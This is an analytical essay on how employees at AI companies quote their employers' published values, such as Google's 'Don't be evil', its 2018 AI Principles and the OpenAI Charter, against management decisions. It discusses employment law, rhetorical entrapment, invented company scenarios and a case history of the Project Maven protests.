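# How AI company employees use their employers' published values against management decisions

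## Company value statements and what it means to have standing

Technology companies publish value statements, which here means any texts that publicly say what a company stands for or will not do, such as mottos, codes of conduct, lists of principles and charters. Employees of AI companies have repeatedly quoted these statements back to management when objecting to a contract, a product or a corporate restructuring. The best-known early case dates from 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. The practice has continued through disputes at Google and OpenAI in 2026. The statements differ greatly in how employees can use them.

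### Four kinds of text

A motto is a single phrase, such as Google's "Don't be evil", which employees coined around 2001. It names no act, so anyone, including management, can apply it to anything. When Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, Alphabet chose a different phrase, "do the right thing". *Google parent Alphabet codifies doing the right thing* (2015) reported that Alphabet defined this as following the law, acting honorably and treating colleagues with respect. Google's code of conduct explained "Don't be evil" in nearly the same way until the spring of 2018, when Quartz printed the old and new versions together. A definition like this narrows a motto considerably, since a weapons contract would satisfy it if the contract was lawful and the people negotiating it were honest and respectful.

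Many companies are required to have a code of conduct, which is a rulebook for staff. Nasdaq's listing rules, reproduced in *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, require every listed company to have a public code that covers all directors, officers and employees and includes an enforcement mechanism. Only the board or one of its committees can waive the code for a director or executive officer, and the company must disclose the waiver. Google wrote its code for its 2004 share offering, according to Business Insider's *Unlike Google, Alphabet doesn't tell employees not to be evil*, and it covers topics ranging from bribery to office dogs. In the January 2024 version, Google warns that it may dismiss employees who break the code, lists the offices that hear complaints, and forbids retaliation against people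 who make them. Google still ends the code by reminding staff not to be evil, and to speak up "if you see something that you think isn't right".

So a code can be enforced, but mostly against individuals. Google's code has detailed rules for an engineer who accepts a gift from a supplier, but none about which lawful customers the company should turn down. In the preface, Google does invite staff to speak up when "the company as a whole may be falling short", which gives dissenters a basis for objecting. But the code also restricts what employees may disclose or say to the press, so an employee who appeals to it publicly may violate it.

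Principles can go further and rule out a described use in advance. A clause that does this is a named prohibition, and the standard example is in the AI Principles that Google issued in June 2018. They open with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and close with a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented them as "concrete standards". The four entries on the list are not equally concrete:

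- The weapons entry excludes weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. An employee can hold a contract up against that, though a seller of general-purpose tools can always reply that injury is not their principal purpose.
- The surveillance entry applies only where the surveillance violates "internationally accepted norms", so the parties first have to agree on what the world accepts.
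- The entry on international law and human rights has the same difficulty, since it refers to "widely accepted principles".
- The entry on overall harm is really a balancing test, a clause that allows a use when its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Google is the one that does the weighing.

Fortune (2018) called the pledge vague on the day it appeared. A committee of nine employees had drafted it, according to an internal email seen by Reuters, whose report Gadgets 360 carried as *Google Bars Uses of Its Artificial Intelligence Tech in Weapons*. A Google official conceded to Reuters that enforcement would be difficult because the company cannot track every use of its tools. The published principles do not name a body to apply them. Google decides that internally and can change its decision. In August 2026, for example, it was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from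 Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

A charter sets out an organisation's purpose and the commitments that follow from it. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first. It also promises to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", which is too broad to count as a named prohibition. The most specific commitment is a duty to act, the stop-and-assist clause, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned,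 safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It does not say who would judge whether a project is value-aligned.

| Kind of text | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Does it name a forbidden act? | Who applies it? |
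|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motto ("Don't be evil") | Google employees | Management | No | Nobody in particular |
| Code of conduct (Google's) | The company, within stock exchange rules | The company; waivers for directors and executives need the board or a board committee | Many, but almost all concern the conduct of staff | Managers, human resources, an ethics office; the board's audit committee for senior executives |
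| Principles (Google's, 2018) | A committee of nine employees | Management | Yes, most clearly for weapons | No body named in the text |
| Charter (OpenAI's) | OpenAI, with comments from insiders and outsiders | OpenAI, which since 2025 has owed California a promise to publish it | No specific use, though it names an act OpenAI must perform | No body named in the text |

The company can rewrite its text in every row of the table, and sometimes it openly reserves the right to do so. By May 2024, the list of excluded applications in the *AI Principles* on Google's website ended with a warning that the list "may evolve". OpenAI's chief executive published a newer set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), alongside the Charter. He made adaptability one of the five principles and promised to be transparent about when and why the others change.

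### At-will employment

Dissenters in the US want something to cite because employment there is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Every state except Montana presumes at-will employment, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, which adds that most other countries allow dismissal only for cause. In California, home to both Google and OpenAI, employment with no specified term may end "at the will of either party on notice to the other" (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024).

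The at-will rule has exceptions. An employer may not dismiss someone for belonging to a protected group, refusing to commit a crime, or reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, and federal labour law protects concerted activity, meaning joint action by workers over their pay or working conditions. These exceptions help an accountant who refuses to falsify the books, but do much less for an engineer who refuses to work on a lawful military contract. According to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers*, workers with a signed contract or a union agreement may also fall outside the rule, but NCSL notes that companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with high-level employees.

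In principle, a company's value statement can sometimes be a contract. Courts in 41 states and the District of Columbia recognise implied contracts of employment, and a handbook or written policy can create one. Employers can usually prevent this with a clear disclaimer, and can reserve the right to change their policies at any time. An employee who quotes the company's principles at a meeting therefore gains little protection against dismissal, but can base an objection on something the company itself has said rather than only on a private conviction that management is free to ignore.

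### Four degrees of standing

In law, standing is the right to bring a case. Here it means what an employee can get by citing a text. It has four degrees, from weakest to strongest: an answer from management, a requirement that management use the text to justify its decision, a formal review, and enforcement by an outside body.

Tarn Audio, an invented company, sells speech-recognition software and wants to license it to a prison operator to transcribe inmates' phone calls. Ruth, an engineer at Tarn, objects.

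Tarn's only value statement is a motto, "Listen well". At a staff meeting, Ruth asks how the prison deal fits that motto. The chief executive replies that prisons need good software too, then takes the next question without conceding anything.

Tarn has published a promise never to build tools for secret monitoring, so the chief executive can no longer justify the deal just by saying "we need the revenue." The chief executive now has to argue that the deal involves no secret monitoring, perhaps because a recorded notice plays before each call. That may be a good argument, but Ruth's colleagues can check it against the promise.

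Tarn also has an ethics panel that must formally review any staff referral within thirty days. Ruth files a referral, and Tarn holds the sale while the panel reads the contract. The panel then approves the sale on condition that calls to lawyers stay out of the system. Every panel member works for Tarn, and the chief executive could abolish the panel next year.

*Outside enforcement.* Tarn has signed an agreement with a state regulator not to sell monitoring tools to prisons. Ruth reports a deal that would break the agreement, and the regulator asks a court to block the deal. The agreement would still bind Tarn if the company rewrote its principles.

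How much standing a value statement gives employees depends on what management has to do once somebody quotes it, not on how stirring the language is. Having standing is also different from winning. A company may drop a contract because it fears resignations, even though the objectors had only a motto to quote, and a formal review may approve exactly what employees objected to.

Real cases also fall between these degrees. The OpenAI Charter came closer to outside enforcement in October 2025, when OpenAI was converting its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object to the restructuring, based on a list of commitments. One is that the new company will publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company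 will use to carry out its mission. A safety committee of the controlling nonprofit keeps the power to halt a model's release. Disputes under the agreement go to a court in San Francisco.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, treats the memorandum as a renewed commitment to the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions". The coalition also concedes that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The memorandum's wording supports the more cautious reading, because the one obligation it states plainly is to publish the Charter. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission,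 but the notice requirement does not mention the Charter. The agreement applies only to its parties, so an OpenAI employee who thinks the company has broken the Charter can take the facts to the attorney general but must rely on the attorney general to act.

OpenAI complied with the memorandum where it set a precise task and a deadline. OpenAI had a year to add another director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 called this the bare minimum, but no one could have obtained even that much by appealing to the phrase "benefits all of humanity".

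### Why companies publish these texts

Companies keep writing value statements, even though employees can turn them against management, partly to recruit and partly to earn public trust. Google writes in its code of conduct that high standards "help us hire great people, build great products, and attract loyal users", and that its reputation with users is its most valuable asset.

The evidence that companies also hope to forestall regulation is more circumstantial. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* noted that the April 2026 principles appeared as American and European regulators were tightening oversight, and OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda that June with the same five principles. Neither fact proves a motive, though a company with its own rules can more easily argue that it needs fewer from a legislature. Value statements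 can also calm employees. Reuters judged in 2018 that Google's AI Principles could help management defuse months of protest.

A recruiting text only works if recruits believe it. Someone who chose OpenAI over another laboratory because of the Charter sees the commitment as part of what they were offered for taking the job, and will feel cheated if the company ignores it. The wording encourages employees to read the Charter as a promise, since "we commit" and "we will not" are how people make promises. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner accuses powerful people and institutions of having "failed to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure". Courts tend to be less willing to treat an employer's statements as binding. NCSL reports that, as a general rule, they treat even a promise of permanent employment as aspirational.

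### The main Google and OpenAI texts, 2000 to 2026

- 2000 or 2001: Google employees coin "Don't be evil"; accounts differ on the year.
- 2004: Google puts the motto in its share prospectus and adopts a code of conduct.
- October 2015: Alphabet adopts "do the right thing" in a separate code.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the OpenAI Charter.
- April to May 2018: Google drops the motto from the preface of its code and keeps it in the last line.
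- 7 June 2018: Google publishes the AI Principles, including four applications it will not pursue.
- 2024: OpenAI cuts the mission statement in its tax filing to one sentence with no mention of safety, a change traced by Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.
- 4 February 2025: Google removes the list of excluded applications, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025).
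- 27 October 2025: OpenAI agrees with California's attorney general that its new company will publish the Charter.
- 26 April 2026: OpenAI publishes "Our principles" and leaves the Charter online.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI states a "core belief" in human control, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

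## Why quoting an employer's own words can work

Employees who quote a value statement against a decision are usually making a short argument:

1. The company has publicly committed itself to X.
2. This decision breaks X.
3. So the company must change the decision or disown X.

Employees who quote their company's published values can argue against a decision without adding a moral premise of their own. Their argument relies on the company's text, a fact about the decision, and the unstated assumption that a company should do what it has said it will do. Few chief executives would deny that assumption in front of their staff.

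The same feature limits the argument. It shows that a decision is inconsistent with the company's published values, and the company can remove the inconsistency by changing either one. Even if every step of the argument is correct, the employee has not shown that the contract is wrong.

Managers can ignore the argument. If they respond, they can dispute the facts, reinterpret the text, override it for a stated reason, or amend it. The drawbacks of each of these responses depend heavily on how the company worded the text.

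### A contract with a border police force

Oskel Vision, an invented company, makes software that analyses video. A border police force offers it a three-year contract to analyse footage from 400 cameras along a stretch of the border. The software would detect people, follow them from one camera to the next, compare their faces with a watchlist and alert the nearest patrol. Some cameras overlook a public road and footpath that about 20,000 people use every day. Daniel, an engineer at Oskel, has read the technical annex and wants the company to turn the contract down.

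Suppose first that Oskel has only a motto, "Technology on people's side". Daniel says that software for catching migrants is not on the migrants' side. The head of sales replies that the software will find people whom smugglers have left to freeze, and that the residents of border towns are people too. Both readings fit the motto, and no fact about the contract would settle which is right, so Daniel can't prove a breach. He can still raise a question that managers would look bad ignoring, and some colleagues may read the motto as he does. But managers can reinterpret the motto without consequence because it never had a fixed meaning.

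Now suppose Oskel has published a specific prohibition: "We will not supply systems that identify people by their faces in public places." Daniel has to show that the system identifies people by their faces, which the annex establishes, and that it does so in a public place, which a map establishes. Any reply management gives now has a downside for Oskel.

- **Disputing the facts.** Managers may answer that Oskel will deliver the software without face matching. If that is true, it ends the argument. But they will have to show staff a revised annex, and the engineers who maintain the software will know if somebody adds face matching later.
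- **Reinterpreting the text.** Oskel's lawyers may argue that a border zone is not a "public place" because the police control it. Daniel can point to the people walking their dogs there. If managers insist, they are also committed to saying that a railway station under police control is not a public place, and the sales team will remember this when a railway calls.
- **Overriding the text.** The chief executive may admit that the contract breaks the rule and sign it anyway, because traffickers use the route. Some employees will respect the candour. But everyone now knows that the rule gives way to a good enough reason, and most customers can supply one.
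- **Amending the text.** Oskel can add "except for law enforcement agencies". This is embarrassing on the day, since it comes close to admitting that the old rule covered the contract. After that it is cheap, because the next police contract won't break any rule.

Finally, suppose Oskel's only test is to weigh benefits against harms. Daniel learns from test results that the software wrongly matches one face in 1,000. With 20,000 passers-by a day, it would flag about 20 innocent people. If one person on the watchlist also passes each day and the software catches them, about 20 of the 21 alerts are mistakes. Managers accept these figures but reply that stopping one trafficker is worth twenty short police checks.

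Daniel has proved a harm but not a breach, because the breach depends on a weighing that Oskel does for itself. He would do better to ask for that weighing in writing. If nobody at Oskel counted the false matches, he can prove that the company didn't properly apply its own test. But the obvious remedy is for Oskel to write a better memo that reaches the same conclusion.

Economists have given a reason to expect this difference between a prohibition and a balancing test. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, argue that a firm calls something like customer service a "value" as "a commitment not to engage in economic calculations", so that an employee won't trade a customer's satisfaction for a larger profit today. They add that colleagues enforce such norms by shunning violators, which works only if violations are easy to detect, so the norms should be very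 coarse. Oskel's prohibition is coarse in this sense, but its balancing test tells employees to make calculations.

### Where the pressure comes from

Political scientists have studied why a government would care about being caught in an inconsistency, and the same question applies to a company challenged by an employee. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigning networks, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink use the term "accountability politics" for the tactic of holding powerful actors to principles they have already endorsed. For instance, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which included human rights provisions, and Soviet dissidents then cited those provisions against it.

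Persuading people to endorse a value is easier than getting them to put it into practice. *Seeing Double*, an article on human rights promotion, distinguishes the campaign to persuade elites that rights are desirable, which has had substantial success, from the more ambitious campaign to make those rights a lasting reality. An employee who quotes a value statement doesn't have to persuade the employer to endorse the value, because it already has.

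The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig worked out the mechanism in more detail in *The Community Trap* (2001). He asked why the European Union had agreed to admit formerly communist countries when most of its members expected to gain little or to lose. Of the twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany favoured an early and firm commitment. Poorer members such as Spain and Portugal stood to lose subsidies. The applicants had very little bargaining power because trade with the EU made up roughly 40 to 65 per cent of most of these countries' total trade, but no more than about 5 per cent of the EU's. They couldn't go to court to enforce a right to join, and no government risked losing an election by opposing them. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of these countries.

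Schimmelfennig's explanation is "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. The member states had said since the 1950s that their community was open to all European peoples who shared its ideals, which required nothing of them while the Cold War lasted. When the Cold War ended, the applicants and their allies quoted these declarations back to them. Governments that opposed enlargement could no longer say so openly without damaging their credibility as members, and Schimmelfennig describes them as rhetorically entrapped.

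Entrapment requires an earlier public commitment, but the commitment doesn't have to be sincere. People who meant it feel ashamed when somebody exposes the inconsistency, while people who didn't mean it worry about their reputation. Either way, Schimmelfennig argues, they stop resisting but usually don't change their minds. If the same holds in companies, managers who drop a contract after a protest may well still think the contract was fine, and employees can expect a similar one later.

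He also says that people try to escape a norm by playing it down, reinterpreting it, questioning its relevance, or appealing to a competing norm. This is harder when the text is clear and internally consistent, which is why Daniel does better with a prohibition than with a motto. The need to stay consistent over time also makes it harder, since somebody can later quote a successful excuse as a commitment.

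The parallel with companies is imperfect. Schimmelfennig doesn't list amending the text as a way to escape, and no government could have rewritten the community's founding treaty alone, whereas a company can edit a web page in an afternoon. The governments pressing for enlargement were also members, and their opponents couldn't remove them as a company can fire an employee. Schimmelfennig also concedes that he has no direct evidence of what the governments he studied were thinking. He infers entrapment largely from the objections they stopped making.

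The tactic works best when the other side has to answer in public. In a recent example, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, pressed for a public statement on whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the EU. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* treats this as typical of his approach. A government that privately prefers to keep a country out has to defend that preference only once it states it publicly. Open letters and questions at staff meetings put managers in a similar position.

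The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) suggests a rival explanation. Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice), that loyalty keeps some of them complaining for longer before they leave, and that complaints are more effective when people can credibly threaten to leave. On this view, managers listen because employees might resign, and quoting the employer's words is useful mainly because it helps many employees agree on a grievance.

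The two explanations lead to different predictions. If entrapment is the main reason employers give in, the wording should matter a great deal, and even employees who are easy to replace should gain something from a clear prohibition. If the threat of exit is the main reason, engineers who are hard to replace should be able to win by quoting only a motto, as Google's staff arguably did over Project Maven in 2018. Most real disputes involve both, so it is hard to credit a victory to the text.

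Either kind of pressure may get employees an answer or a justification, but a standing review body is a larger concession. Lall, in *Making Global Governance Accountable*, argues that international institutions are more likely to adopt grievance systems and similar mechanisms when dense civil society networks put pressure on their member states, especially the most powerful ones. Companies are a different setting, but his argument suggests that employees who want a review body should organise and direct their pressure at the people the chief executive has to satisfy.

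### Loyal objectors

An employee who quotes the company's values also presents the objection as an act of loyalty. Meyerson and Scully's *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995) describes "tempered radicals", people committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may be at odds with its dominant culture. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing based on the idea, gives the example of Jennifer Donaldson, a senior manager at a medical equipment company and the only woman at her level. When the men interrupted her in a meeting and began arguing among themselves, she told them that they could start listening to each other if they wanted to get work done, or she wouldn't waste her time there. The company's president thanked her afterwards and promised to run better meetings.

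CGO Insights attributes part of her success to phrasing her objection in the accepted terms of using time well. Daniel's appeal to Oskel's prohibition has the same advantage, because his managers can agree with him without adopting his politics.

Some managers may even welcome it. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that a gap between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does isn't necessarily bad, because the talk can stimulate improvement. They develop the point in *Talk-action Dynamics* (2019), using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what people do in saying something, such as making a promise, and the effect on those who hear it. A promise is still a promise if everybody ignores it, but whether it changes anything depends on who takes it up, which the speaker can't control. When Oskel publishes its prohibition,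 it makes a promise, and Daniel is one of the people who can take it up.

Some interview evidence from the company side supports this. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate responsibility professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US, and one executive described public statements as a "commitment device", according to a summary by her publisher, Emerald Publishing. An executive at Oskel who already dislikes the border contract could use the prohibition this way against the sales department, and Daniel's objection would give that executive a reason to bring it up.

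*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a purely theoretical article, accepts that lofty talk can attract scrutiny from an organisation's own members, but argues that they will disengage if managers respond with more of the same.

### What the studies of value statements found

The large empirical studies test whether companies live up to the values they advertise, which is a slightly different question from whether quoting those values helps. Guiso and colleagues read the websites of the S&P 500 companies between June and October 2011. Of these, 85% had a section on corporate values. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70%. Advertised values had no detectable correlation with profitability, stock market valuation or the frequency of class actions against the company. The exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at firms that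 advertised integrity.

The results were different for what employees believed. The study used surveys from 679 companies that had applied for a place on a list of the best American workplaces, covering about 410,000 full-time employees across all years of the data. Employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words". A one standard deviation increase in perceived integrity was associated with a market valuation, relative to the firm's assets, that was 0.19 standard deviations higher, profitability that was 0.09 standard deviations higher, and a unionised share of the workforce that was 0.24 standard deviations lower.

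These are correlations among firms that chose to apply, and the economists partly acknowledge this limit when they warn that their results do not prove causation. Profitable firms may find it easier to keep their word. But if the relationship is even partly causal, it helps to explain why managers would worry about an employee like Daniel. The company may benefit much less from the text on its website than from its staff's belief that managers keep their word, and Daniel puts that belief at risk.

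*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2020, compared companies' official values with employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers. The researchers used more than 1.2 million reviews, and had both reviews and official values for 444 companies. For each of nine common values, they ranked companies within their industries by how much the official statement emphasized the value, and again by how positively employees wrote about it. All nine correlations between the two rankings were very weak, and four, including those for collaboration and diversity, were negative.

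The article summarises this as no correlation, which is a little too strong, because one of its notes reports tiny but statistically significant correlations for agility, innovation and respect. Employees can still learn almost nothing about how a company behaves from its published values.

Quoting a company's value statements can still be useful when the company doesn't live up to them, because the gap between its words and its conduct gives employees something to object to. But the findings show that a company can live with that gap for a long time, so the gap alone puts little pressure on managers until somebody makes an issue of it.

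*When Company Values Backfire* (Edmondson and Cha, 2002) describes an advertising agency whose chief executive had promoted strong values and whose staff came to see his decision to expand the firm as greed. Edmondson and Cha returned to the subject in a longer paper in 2006. According to the finance magazine *CFO*, which reported more detail from their interviews, some employees had taken the agency's talk of diversity, teamwork and camaraderie as a rejection of hierarchy. When four long-serving colleagues became shareholders, one resentful employee complained that the founder had set up a company in which "everyone's on the same level". Managers said the agency had never worked like that.

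Evidence from one firm can't show how common such misunderstandings are. But it exposes a weakness in the first step of the argument, since the employee and the company may sincerely disagree about what the company committed to. The firm's employees also tended not to take their grievances to senior managers, who were therefore usually the last to know, so Daniel is unusual in speaking up at all.

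### The case against quoting the company

The most principled objection to the tactic is that it accepts the company's terms of debate. Daniel has built his case on the prohibition of face recognition. If Oskel offers to identify people by the way they walk instead, the prohibition no longer applies, but the police will still follow the same people. Daniel can still object, but he will seem to be changing his story. Donaldson's complaint had a similar limit. An argument about wasted time can lead to better meetings without anyone asking why the men talked over the only woman at her level.

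Hirschman noticed a related danger among officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Glessmer (2025), reflecting on Meyerson and Scully's article, writes that when people hold back from calling things out, they also fail to show others who feel the same way that they are not alone.

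Employees can get around some of this by arguing both that the contract breaks the company's rule and that it would be wrong even if it didn't. But managers can then choose which argument to answer, and they will probably prefer the moral one, because everyone is entitled to an opinion on moral questions.

A second objection is that the tactic gives the company a reason to delete the text. Step three of the argument allows the company to disown X, so employees can hardly complain when it does, as Google did when it removed its list of excluded AI applications in 2025. Staff and recruits do at least learn the company's position when it deletes the text. And dissenters gain little from a prohibition that nobody dares to quote for fear of losing it, though it may still be useful to everyone else. If Oskel's managers have been quietly turning down face recognition contracts because of the rule,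 the public could lose a working protection as a result of Daniel's protest.

The third worry is that companies will learn to promise less. They have not stopped publishing values. Guiso and colleagues found them at 85% of S&P 500 firms in 2011, and a study in MIT Sloan Management Review found them at 84% of a somewhat different set of 531 large organisations eight years later. But these figures only count statements, and a company worried about people like Daniel could keep publishing values while replacing the prohibition with a motto.

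Vague values can also cause problems for a company, though. Edmondson and Cha advised leaders to spell out what they mean in concrete terms, because employees who have to guess at a value's meaning may read more into it than the company intended. Oskel's lawyers would presumably still prefer vague wording, because Daniel could more easily prove a breach of a precise rule, even though a vague one leaves him free to believe that the company promised him much more.

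## Project Maven: how a motto helped win a written rule

When Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract in early 2018, Google had no published rule on military work that they could cite. They had a motto, the company's history of mostly avoiding defence contracts, and skills that other employers wanted. Within about three months of the contract becoming public, Google decided to let it lapse and published the AI Principles.

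### Where the motto came from

Amit Patel, an early Google engineer, wrote "don't be evil" on an office whiteboard. According to The Week's *The stories behind 3 great business mantras*, Google's human resources team met senior staff a few years later to list the company's values, and Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, proposed Patel's phrase to cover them all. Kuria's 2017 interview, *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups*, dates the meeting to 2000. O'Reilly's book chapter *Don't Do Evil* dates it to 2001 and adds that Google's engineers had been scoffing at the exercise.

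The founders soon adopted the phrase as their own. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, which accompanied the 2004 share offering, "Don't be evil" heads a two-paragraph section. The founders tell investors that Google will be better off in the long term if it does good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". Their examples, all from the search business, are that nobody can pay for a better place in the results and that Google labels its advertisements clearly. The section does not mention military customers. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* calls the motto the company's "moral compass" for hard choices.

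The motto gave little guidance even to Buchheit, who proposed it. When Kuria asked him whether Google had stayed true to it, he brought up China, where Google had cooperated with the government and later left the market, so that people there could not use its services at all. "Which is the greater evil? It's hard to say," he replied.

### The drone contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. The project's software was supposed to pick out objects in up to 38 categories. Google won a share of the work that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The terms barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

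Google's own executives immediately saw that the deal could bring bad publicity. In emails from that month, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud division, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, predicted that the news would get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, which it never did.

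In late February 2018, somebody shared information about the project on an internal mailing list, and an argument spread through the company. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, broke the story on the news site Gizmodo in early March. A Google spokesperson told them that Google was supplying open-source machine learning tools for use on unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The spokesperson also said Google was developing "policies and safeguards" for the military use of machine learning. Google had therefore promised some kind of policy a month before the staff letter became public, but had not said what it would forbid.

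### From the first meetings to the AI Principles

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, did most of the defending. She told employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons, and told a town hall that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In a March interview with Bloomberg, she called Google's share a "tiny piece" and gave the example of scanning footage for landmines, "saving lives kind of things". Mark Bergen of Bloomberg reported that staff questioned her and other executives at several company-wide meetings. One person there recalled another justification, that a less scrupulous rival would do the work if Google didn't, and called that argument "terrible".

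More than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the staff letter by 4 April, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it for the New York Times in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Greene held another town hall the following week. According to *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018), citing the trade publication Defense One, she told staff that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without such guidelines.

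This did not end the protest. By mid-May almost 4,000 people had signed the petition, a little under 5% of Alphabet's 85,000 employees, and one employee told Bergen it was among the largest in the company's history. About a dozen people resigned. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) gives their reasons as ethical concerns and a lack of transparency, and quotes one who had grown "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* also lists two grievances unrelated to drones, Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its record on diversity.

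Academics joined the protest in the same week. Their open letter had more than 90 signatures at its release (Stanford CIS, *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*) and more than 700 by the start of June (The Intercept, 2018). They asked Google to end the contract, stay out of military technology, keep users' personal data away from military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons (letter reproduced in ICRAC, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*). They also quoted the motto, treating it as a promise to use people's data for the benefit of society.

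On Friday 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes the email the organisers sent the signers that afternoon, which began "Today was big". They wrote that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". The Intercept's sources described a smaller concession. They said Google would finish the work it had agreed to do and had not ruled out other military AI contracts. On 7 June, Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles, which included a pledge not to build weapons.

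### What the letter argued

Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints the short staff letter in full. The motto appears in one sentence, where the signers respond to the point that Microsoft and Amazon also worked with the Pentagon. They wrote that this made the contract no less risky for Google, because its history, its motto and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. They used the motto as evidence that Google had more to lose than its competitors, and never claimed that Maven was evil and therefore broke the motto.

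The signers also wrote that Google could not outsource moral responsibility for its technologies to third parties, and quoted a second statement of the company's values: "every one of our users is trusting us. Never jeopardize that. Ever." This is firmer than the motto because it at least specifies something the company must not do. But Maven used footage from government drones, not the data of Google's users, so the argument also depended on people trusting Google less with their email once they knew it worked on drone surveillance. That prediction may well be right, but managers were free to make a different one.

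The letter's case would be almost as strong without the sentence containing the motto. Most of the letter is about consequences for the company. The signers warned four times of damage to Google's brand, its reputation or the public's trust, and once of damage to its ability to compete for talent. They also argued that helping the US government with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes" was morally unacceptable. That argument would hold even if Google had never published any values.

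Two passages in the founders' 2004 letter that the signers didn't use might have served them better. The promise to forgo short-term gains applies fairly directly to a sales team chasing a contract, and the statement that Google "is organized around the ability to attract and leverage the talent" of exceptional people supports the signers' warning about recruiting.

The signers asked Google to cancel Maven immediately. They also asked it, in the opening paragraph and again at the end, to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". This second request went much further, since it would have applied to every later contract too. It also shows that the signers did not think "Don't be evil" was enough, because they asked for an explicit, enforced ban on military work instead of asking Google to apply the motto.

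### Testing Google's replies

Google's main reply was that the work was "non-offensive". This was a defensible description of the software, which labelled objects in video for a person to look at. The signers accepted that Greene's assurances excluded "a narrow set of direct applications", but said the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once Google delivered it.

Their answer was good, because whether video analysis is offensive depends on how the customer uses it. The Defense Department's description of Maven, which Gray quotes, refers to video collected "in support of counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations". EFF, a digital rights group, concluded from the public record that the system would flag people or objects for human review, and that missile strikes on them would sometimes follow. Bloomberg News found that several people at Google, including AI engineers,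 dismissed the "non-offensive" argument.

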